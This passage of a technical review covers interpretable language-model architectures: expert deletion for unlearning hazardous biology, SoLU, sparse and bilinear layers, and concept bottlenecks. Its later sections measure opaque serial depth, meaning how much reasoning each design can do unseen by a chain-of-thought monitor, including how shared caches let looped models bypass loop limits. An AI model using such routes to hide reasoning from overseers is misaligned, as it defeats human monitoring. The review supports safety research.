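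In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

The clean-up step is essential. In another model, Intern-S2, deletion before the clean-up lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9%. The new experts therefore held some of the knowledge, but much of it was in other parts of the model. After the clean-up, the score was 29.6%.

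Jin and colleagues also report that REX resists later fine-tuning much better than other methods. After 250 million tokens of general training, the Qwen model's score rose to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they fine-tuned the REX model with the hazardous experts still attached and deleted them afterwards. A developer could do this before release, but the test doesn't show whether REX holds up when an outsider fine-tunes the released model, which is the main danger with open weights.

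Physical deletion avoids one way that unlearning can fail. According to *GRIP* (2026), unlearning can leave knowledge in some experts' weights and change the router so that it sends the relevant questions to other experts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses no learned router. It adds small modules to each feed-forward layer and uses labels on the training data to decide which module learns from which text. The developer knows each module's subject, having chosen it, but not how the module works.

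### Scale, and what a label leaves out

| Design | Largest model | Tokens used in training | Causal test of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1B parameters | 100B | deletion of large groups |
| MoE-X | 0.56B active parameters | about 33B | none |
| Rank-1 experts | 0.08B parameters | 1.6B | blocking and rewriting single experts |
| EMO | 14B parameters | 1,000B | removal of all but one subject's experts |

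These models are all much smaller than current frontier models. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as EMO, almost 700 times as many as the largest Monet and more than 30,000 times as many as the rank-1 model. REX works on existing models of up to 35 billion parameters, but its experts have a known subject rather than a readable function. The strongest causal evidence about single experts comes from the smallest model, and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that it generalises to models with billions of parameters.

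Even a perfect label would describe only part of an expert's role. The expert that promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier" raises the scores of opposite answers. If the question is which of two events came first, this expert helps the model produce a word about time, but something else has to determine which word. The causal tests measure the total probability of time words, so they don't show how the model selects the right one.

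A narrow trigger, such as "Bayesian" for one of Monet's experts, is no better than any other routing record as evidence of what the expert contributes. Reading the expert's output through the unembedding matrix helps most in the last layers, where experts affect the next word directly. An expert in an early layer may mainly affect the computation in later layers. The list of words its output promotes could then look mixed even though the expert has one clear function, or look coherent but miss the expert's main effect.

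As in ordinary MoE models, labels for single experts also leave out how experts work together. The rank-1 model runs 12 experts in each of its 8 layers for every token, and none of these designs limits how many earlier experts an expert can respond to. Weight-sparse transformers limit such connections by setting most of their weights to zero.

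## What do other designs built for transparency gain, and what do they cost?

Some researchers have tried to make the dense transformer itself easier to interpret by changing its activation function, weights or training. One early attempt seemed to have no drawbacks, but its designers then found signs that it had made some features harder to see.

### Softmax linear units

Anthropic's softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the threshold function in each feed-forward layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, define it as

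$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

where *x* contains the inputs to all the layer's neurons. Because softmax weights add up to 1, the neurons compete. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore favours features that occupy one neuron over features spread across many.

On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. SoLU models of 1 to 64 layers then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

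They then judged neurons without knowing which model each came from, counting a neuron as interpretable if one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers. At the largest size, 50 billion parameters, it rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons judged per model, that is a rise from 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be chance.

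But LayerNorm also enlarges the small activations that SoLU has suppressed. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after LayerNorm than before. They suspect that the model represents some features in these small activations, where they are harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations don't show what it does when weakly active.

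### Where later designs put the constraint

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey the designs that followed. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. One group of designs encourages an otherwise standard network to use few of its parts at a time. Another gives each operation a clear mathematical form, a description that suits bilinear layers. A third divides the network into modules, as MoE models do, and a fourth ties its internal values to named concepts. The last group separates a representation into independent pieces. Backpack language models, for example, give each word several fixed "sense" vectors and predict from a weighted sum of them.

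### Neurons that are exactly zero

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) fixes the weakness in SoLU by setting weak activations to exactly zero, so that later steps cannot enlarge them. The paper trains five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the main model, each feed-forward layer computes 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active.

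A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model, then used each description to distinguish passages where the neuron was active from passages where it was inactive. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

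The dense model with equal loss has only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needs eight times as many. It also has to compute all of them before it can choose eight, which means at least four times as much feed-forward computation. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure this trade-off and fitted the formula

$$L \approx 1.70\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where *L* is the loss, *M* the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and *K* the number of active neurons. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and 2.3 times as many neurons make up for it. Whether the formula holds for models of useful size is unknown.

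Because the active neurons and their output directions are known exactly, the model can also be used to test other tools. An SAE trained on one layer's output should recover the output directions of that layer's neurons. Even with the correct number of features and sparsity, the closest SAE direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to the true one. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. This is a reason for caution about the studies of experts and SSMs that rely on SAEs, although a tiny model of children's stories may not be representative.

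### Weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in a dense transformer reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose neurons have only a few connections each (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

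The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

One of these tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

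- The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first number as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists provided a stronger test. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Two brackets in 40 tokens produce the same average as one bracket in 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake, as do similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence than the circuit's small size because the prediction was about the whole model's behaviour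 on new inputs.

A small circuit can misrepresent how a model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the search for a small circuit also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to give these answers a probability of roughly 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Training on stories would not have taught the model this rule, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

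In another task, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when two people in a sentence had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one. Drori set the removed nodes to zero and thinks that fixing them at their average values, as the OpenAI team did, might have produced more faithful circuits. The criticism concerns the search for circuits, not the sparse models themselves.

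Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to predict where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. The program passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired no more than 25%.

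In the OpenAI model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which makes the weight's effect harder to measure, but the sparse model still did better among weights with effects of similar size. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does.

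Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, but they are inefficient when a matrix has only a few scattered nonzero weights. The researchers expect that weight-sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, and they have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

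They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. When they changed the value that the sparse model uses to represent the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A second example, involving colons, worked less well. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also looks for circuits in dense models, but it decomposes their weights to avoid the computation that sparse training requires.

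### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is the common SwiGLU layer without its smooth threshold function:

$$h = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Each neuron is now a weighted sum of products of pairs of input numbers. For any output direction, an analyst can combine all the neurons into a single symmetric matrix *Q*. The layer's output in that direction is then

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

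where the $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of *Q* and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. The equation holds for every possible input, so the analyst can study the layer from its weights alone, without choosing a set of texts. SwiGLU has no such form, because the effect of its threshold changes with the input.

Suppose an output is the product $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 after the word "not" and $x_2$ is 1 when the model expects a negative word. The decomposition is

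$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The two terms cancel if only one input is active, and the output is 1 if both are. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found almost exactly this structure in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature promotes words such as "good" when a negation is present and words such as "bad" are expected. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66.

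They chose this circuit as an illustration, but also tested many other features in models of up to 16 layers. Two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75. This figure includes only tokens where the feature was active, so it doesn't show how often the approximation would wrongly predict activity.

To apply the method to a deep model, Pearce and colleagues needed SAEs to choose the output directions, which made the analysis depend on a set of texts again. The formula also covers only one layer. Each further bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs that can multiply together, so ten layers can produce products of 1,024 numbers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to bilinear attention. It represents a whole network by its separate layers because the full expression for a deep network is too large to write out.

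Bilinear layers perform almost as well as standard layers. Pearce and colleagues report the same loss for equal training time and a marginally worse loss for equal data. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the practical obstacle is that deployed models use versions of these layers that have a threshold, so a developer who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch.

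### Confining a capability to one part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes where a network learns. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the adjustment by a mask that depends on the example:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *η* the step size and *L* the loss. An entry of the mask *m* is 1 if example *x* may update that weight, and 0 otherwise. A developer might let texts about viruses update only a reserved block of neurons. The rest of the network still processes those texts but isn't updated on them, so deleting the block should remove most of the network's knowledge of viruses.

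REX applies the same principle to experts, but it requires a further clean-up, which shows that the separation can be incomplete. The developer also needs to label the training data, and some labels will be wrong.

Golechha and colleagues (2025) separate a network without labels. They divide the neurons into groups and add a training penalty that favours connections within groups over connections between them. They measure the separation by the share of the squared weights that lies within groups. With four equal groups, this share is about 0.25 for an ordinary network and 1 for four networks that don't interact. An analyst can then study each group separately but has to find out what it does, whereas with gradient routing the developer chooses each part's subject in advance. Neither method makes the computation inside a part easier to read.

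### Concept bottlenecks

A concept-bottleneck model computes values for a list of named concepts and bases its output on those values. If a model's score for the word "ambulance" is 3 times its value for "injury" plus its value for "road traffic", values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 2.9. Setting "injury" to zero lowers the score to 0.2. A user can therefore see why the word's score is high and change it by editing the concept values.

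No list of concepts contains everything a model needs to predict text, so a strict bottleneck lowers accuracy by discarding the rest. Hybrid versions, described in the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, add a side channel for the missing information. This restores performance but weakens the guarantee, much as LayerNorm did for SoLU, because the explanation no longer covers everything that affects the output. One hybrid for language models, CB-LLM, uses extra training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel.

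Guide Labs has built a model of this type, Steerling-8B, with 8.4 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than the weight-sparse and bilinear models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its training on 1.2 trillion tokens of general text and another 150 billion with more code and maths. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train.

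Steerling-8B has 33,732 supervised concepts, and a user can replace the value of any of them while the model runs. But changing a concept doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors despite "near-perfect internal representations".

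### The costs on one scale

The most useful way to compare these designs is by how much computation each needs to match a standard dense model's loss. Some published results convert directly to this measure. For example, a model that performs like a dense model 30% to 50% smaller needs about 1.4 to 2 times the parameters to make up the difference, and roughly 1.4 to 2 times the computation on the same data.

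| Design | Computation needed to match a dense model | Largest model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | about 1× | 50B parameters | Elhage and colleagues |
| SoLU alone | about 1.4× to 2× | not stated | Elhage and colleagues |
| Bilinear layers | about 1× | 16 layers | Pearce and colleagues |
| Eight active neurons per layer | at least 4× in the feed-forward layers | 5 layers | Korznikov and colleagues |
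| Weight-sparse transformer | 100× to 1,000× | tens of millions of nonzero weights | Gao, Rajaram and colleagues |

Steerling-8B can't be placed on this scale because benchmark scores don't convert into loss, and its benchmark gap could come from the bottleneck, a smaller training budget or different data. Gradient routing can't be placed on it either, because its drawbacks depend on how much data the developer has to label and how cleanly the subject separates from others. Among the expert designs, Monet is near the low end of the scale.

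These multipliers may also change with model size. The penalty for SoLU without LayerNorm was greater in larger models, and the interpretability gain from SoLU with LayerNorm was smaller in the largest model. Researchers have not yet trained a bilinear or weight-sparse model large enough to show whether either design has the same problem.

The benefits are hard to compare because studies measure different things, such as the share of neurons with an obvious meaning, the size of a circuit or the number of eigenvectors that matter. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted measure of intrinsic interpretability. Designs with smaller drawbacks also bring smaller benefits. A bilinear layer allows exact analysis of one layer's arithmetic but doesn't make its features monosemantic, while weight sparsity simplifies the connections throughout the model.

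The benefit of any special design also depends on how readable ordinary models already are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If researchers can find small circuits among the neurons of an ordinary model, a weight-sparse model must offer more than that to justify 100 times the computation.

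## How much reasoning can each architecture do without writing it down?

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought sees only the reasoning the model writes down. In a standard transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return from the last layer to the first only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that long chains of reasoning in a transformer must therefore pass through the text. Other architectures have additional routes back to the first layer that don't consist of words.

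### Routes back to the first layer

Before they write a token, some looped transformers repeat their whole stack of layers, while others repeat only the middle layers. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe both with one formula. If $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run *R* times and $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once, the effective depth is

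$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + R\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs each token through its 48 layers four times, the equivalent of 192 layers. The repeated passes add computation but no parameters.

A model with a continuous latent chain of thought feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Meta's Coconut is the standard example. The vector can carry far more information than a token. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, a token is one of 262,144 possibilities, so it carries at most 18 bits, while the final vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total. Some designs fall between text and unrestricted vectors. One feeds back a weighted average of several tokens' vectors, and another adds new tokens that have no meaning in any human language.

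A text diffusion model starts from masked or random text and revises the whole passage over a series of steps. In LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass from one step to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes continuous vectors between steps, so it can carry forward information that does not appear in the text.

A model with persistent latent memory stores activations and reads them back in later conversations, so a result from the last layer in one conversation can enter the first layer in another. Many current systems instead store memories as text, which an overseer can read.

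### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these designs, because a layer can contain one operation or dozens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more precise measure. It treats a network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

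Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time and count once. Adding up *n* numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
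|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | none | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Width has little effect on this depth. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the two sums would take 10 steps each instead of 2, and the depth would rise from 9 to 25. Adding sixteen hidden layers of four neurons to the original network would raise it to 73.

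Different circuits can compute the same function, so a network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The circuit must be of reasonable size (polynomial in the number of parameters), because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any network with a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers count the steps in a circuit they know, which gives an upper bound on the depth.

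*Opaque* serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through none of the values the analyst treats as interpretable, such as the tokens the model reads and writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can have a very large total depth but an opaque depth of only one pass through its layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque depth by hand and found 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62.

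The measure matters for oversight because complexity theorists believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. If a harmful plan requires that much serial reasoning, a shallow model has to write some of that reasoning down. The argument doesn't cover harmful behaviour that requires little serial reasoning, and it doesn't guarantee that the written part is honest or easy to follow.

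### How depth grows in each design

Let *L* be the number of layers, *D* the width of the vectors and *T* the number of tokens. In a transformer, attention reads from earlier tokens at one layer and writes its result at the next, so a path that moves to a later token also moves up. It can do this at most *L* times. Each layer involves sums over the width and over the text, which take about $\log D$ and $\log T$ steps, so the opaque depth is

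$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

The symbol *O* means the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the length of the text adds only a few steps per layer. For Gemma 3 12B, the hand count gives $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$, so doubling the text adds 16 steps to more than 8,000.

In a recurrent network, the state can move from one token to the next without moving up a layer. A path can therefore take *T* steps along the text as well as *L* steps upward, which gives

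$$O\big((L+T)\log D\big)$$

The tokens the model writes don't interrupt this path, because the state passes alongside them. The path's depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A latent chain of thought repeats the whole pass for every thought. With $T_{\text{cot}}$ thoughts, the transformer's bound becomes

$$O\big(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

This assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If a tool could reliably translate each one into words, they would count as interpretable and the extra factor would disappear.

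In a model with persistent latent memory, *L*, *T* and *D* do not limit how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can get. The model can read a stored vector, process it further and store the result, and it can repeat this in every later conversation. The length of the chain is limited only by how many times the model runs.

If a diffusion model passes only tokens between steps, its opaque depth is that of a single pass, however many steps it takes. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that readable intermediate text doesn't always explain the reasoning. If one step produces "The answer is 8" and the next produces "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its guess but not why. An ordinary chain of thought is more likely to give the reason, because it imitates how people write out arguments.

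### Why Mamba is not a classic recurrent network

The bound for recurrent networks greatly overstates the depth of an SSM. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token, for example $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$. There is no known general way to compress a thousand nested applications of tanh into a few steps. An SSM's update is linear, and two linear updates always combine into one. Writing $b_t$ for the new input $B_t x_t$,

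$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The combined update has the same form as a single one, so the circuit can combine updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, in a procedure called a parallel scan. In the earlier three-token example, the second update multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds −0.2, and the third multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 0.6. The combined update multiplies it by 0.45 and adds 0.5, which turns the first state, 2, into 1.4, as before. A text of 65,536 tokens needs only 16 rounds of combining.

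The scan works because the layer computes $A_t$ and $b_t$ from its input at token *t*, not from the previous state, so all the updates are available at the start. If the decay depended on the previous state, the circuit would have to compute each state before it could compute the next update.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, classes Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Mamba usually runs token by token when it generates text, but this doesn't affect its depth, which depends on the function and not on how a computer runs it.

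The delta rule, which Kimi K3 uses in a modified form, takes more steps than Mamba's update but still allows this shortcut. In the notation used earlier, it multiplies the old state by $a_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$, where *I* is the identity matrix. This is linear in the state, but combining two updates requires multiplying full matrices. With keys of 128 numbers, each round of the scan takes about 9 steps, compared with 2 for Mamba's separate decay factors. Over 16 rounds, the total is roughly 144 steps per layer instead of 32, while a nonlinear recurrent layer would need at least 65,536.

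Linearity therefore limits how much serial reasoning can happen in one layer's state. The state can still hold a great deal of information that the model never writes down, so it can be hard to interpret even when serial depth is low.

### Do mixture-of-experts models have lower depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates an upper bound from a model's code. They applied it to an MoE model with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters, and concluded that MoE models likely have lower depth than dense ones. But their comparison changes several other things as well:

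| | MoE model | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Length of text, in tokens | 512 | 128,000 |
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Depth per layer | 146 | 235 |

The difference in text length accounts for little of the total gap of 7,172 steps. By the hand formula, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove 128 steps, or 208 if its local attention windows also shrank to that length.

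The difference in layer count explains about two thirds of the gap. At 235 steps per layer, removing 20 of Gemma's layers would save about 4,700 steps. The difference in width explains only about 200 steps. The hand count includes seven sums over the width of the residual stream in each of the 28 layers, and each sum takes one step fewer at a width of 2,048 than at 3,840.

Normalisation may explain much of the remainder. Gemma 3 normalises its queries and keys, as well as the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. Counted by hand, these extra operations add 50 steps per layer, or 1,400 over 28 layers. The program's counts for Gemma models are nearly 30% higher than the hand counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their MoE model "vanilla", so it may lack these operations.

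None of these differences is due to experts, and an MoE layer is not inherently shallower than a dense one. Adding up the contributions of 16,384 neurons in a dense layer takes 14 steps. Doing the same for eight active experts with 2,048 neurons each also takes 14 steps, 11 to add up the neurons within each expert and 3 to add up the experts' outputs. The router requires more steps, though some can run in parallel with the experts.

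MoE designs could still lower depth indirectly, because they let developers add parameters without adding layers. Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of *active* parameters. On that trend, a model that uses a sixteenth of its parameters for each token would be half as deep as a dense model with the same total, but no shallower than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Researchers could test the effect of the experts themselves by running the program on two models that differ only in their feed-forward layers. This would take almost no compute, since the program needs a model's code but not a trained copy.

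### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

The calculated depth depends on which values the analyst marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice partly to judgement. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a value alone, and whether training optimised that value to resemble human writing.

Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a rule. An output interrupts an opaque path only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

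- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The output can contain only tokens whose meaning comes from that pretraining.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

Training must also not send gradients from later computation back through the output, since that could gradually turn the output into a private code. The resulting measure is called NLS depth.

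Redwood's rule is stricter than DeepMind's approach for some designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count mixtures of token vectors as interpretable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood's rule treats them as opaque because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. Both groups count diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps as interpretable, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect that these models will be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning.

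The rule is more lenient about legibility. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that developers can calculate the depth before training and use it to decide what to build. NLS depth therefore can't replace tests of whether a trained model's reasoning is legible.

Redwood also allows more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This makes the counts lower. Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of at most 1,954, compared with DeepMind's bound of 4,490 for the same model, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. For a standard transformer with text length *S* and width *d*, the approximate formula is

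$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

A model with 64 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 65,536 tokens, would have a depth of 64 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 5,184. The table applies this figure to the other designs. The row for the classic recurrent network assumes 12 steps per token, the number needed to sum 4,096 numbers.

| Design | Approximate depth |
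|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,200 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run 4 times | 21,000 |
| Diffusion, 50 steps, only tokens passed on | 5,200 |
| Diffusion, 50 steps, vectors also passed on | 260,000 |
| Classic recurrent network | 790,000 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 thoughts | 5,200,000 |
| Persistent latent memory | no fixed limit |

For comparison, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice doubles its depth immediately. But a looped model can have fewer layers, and 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 run once.

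The count gives trivial and important steps equal weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a long normalisation procedure twice in every layer. The procedure has no learned parameters and operates on only 16 numbers. Over 61 layers, it adds about 12,200 steps to the count, although nobody thinks the model could reason in them. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They regard Kimi K3's high depth, which comes from its recurrent layers, as a real but moderate concern.

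Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A group of deeply recurrent agents that exchanged vectors could do far more unreadable computation than one such agent, yet have about the same depth. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation done without passing through readable text.

### When a limit on loops is not a limit on depth

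A developer's promise never to run more than eight loops per token would bound a looped model's opaque depth if each loop could read only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. But some designs share the cache between loops, because storing separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory.

Suppose a model runs eight loops on each token but has room to store the results of only four. Loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 6 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. On the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 5 stored for the previous token. A chain of computation can therefore run from loop 1 to loop 5 on one token, then enter loop 1 on the next. Each token adds four loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens it can be about 4,000 loops long.

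The paper that introduced the looped model Huginn proposed such a scheme. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The model must still write tokens to continue the chain, but those tokens need not contain any of the reasoning. A limit on loops per token is therefore informative only if the developer also discloses how the cache works, which is one of the issues in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

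### What models can do without a chain of thought

Depth describes how much serial reasoning an architecture permits, but a model may not learn to use all of it. Researchers study how much it uses by measuring no-CoT capability, which is what the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This is closer than depth to what an overseer cares about, but it is harder to measure. A model may perform below its ability when it has to answer immediately, and fine-tuning it to answer immediately may teach it abilities it didn't have. Developers also can't measure no-CoT capability before training the model.

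OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) reports that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It calls measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

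A plausible explanation for the link with perplexity is that much human writing gives results without showing the steps. To predict "391" after "17 × 23 =", a model has to multiply within a single forward pass, and pretraining rewards it for learning to do so. A model that predicts text better may therefore be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, even with the same number of layers.

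In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong author draganover (2026) argues that models with lower perplexity are reliably more capable without a chain of thought, and that architecture can increase this capability further. The author calls on all leading developers to publish how the two measures are related in their own models. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and deeper, so a correlation across released models can't show how much perplexity, size and depth each contribute.

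If perplexity affects no-CoT capability independently of depth, MoE layers could make chains of thought less informative even though they add no depth. Mankash and colleagues trained an MoE baseline that predicted text much better than their dense baseline with the same number of layers. Nobody has tested whether the two models also differ in no-CoT capability, but a developer who tracks only depth could miss a relevant change of this kind.

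### Are looped models harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested monitorability in October 2026. In five of their eight tasks, they gave a model a question and the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, they gave it a condition that should affect the answer. A second model then checked whether the chain of thought showed that the guess or condition had influenced the answer.

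A model may solve some questions without the hint, so a monitor shouldn't have to flag every correct answer. If accuracy is 40% without the hint and 80% with it, at least half of the correct answers given with the hint depend on it. If the monitor flags 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Scores above 1 count as 1.

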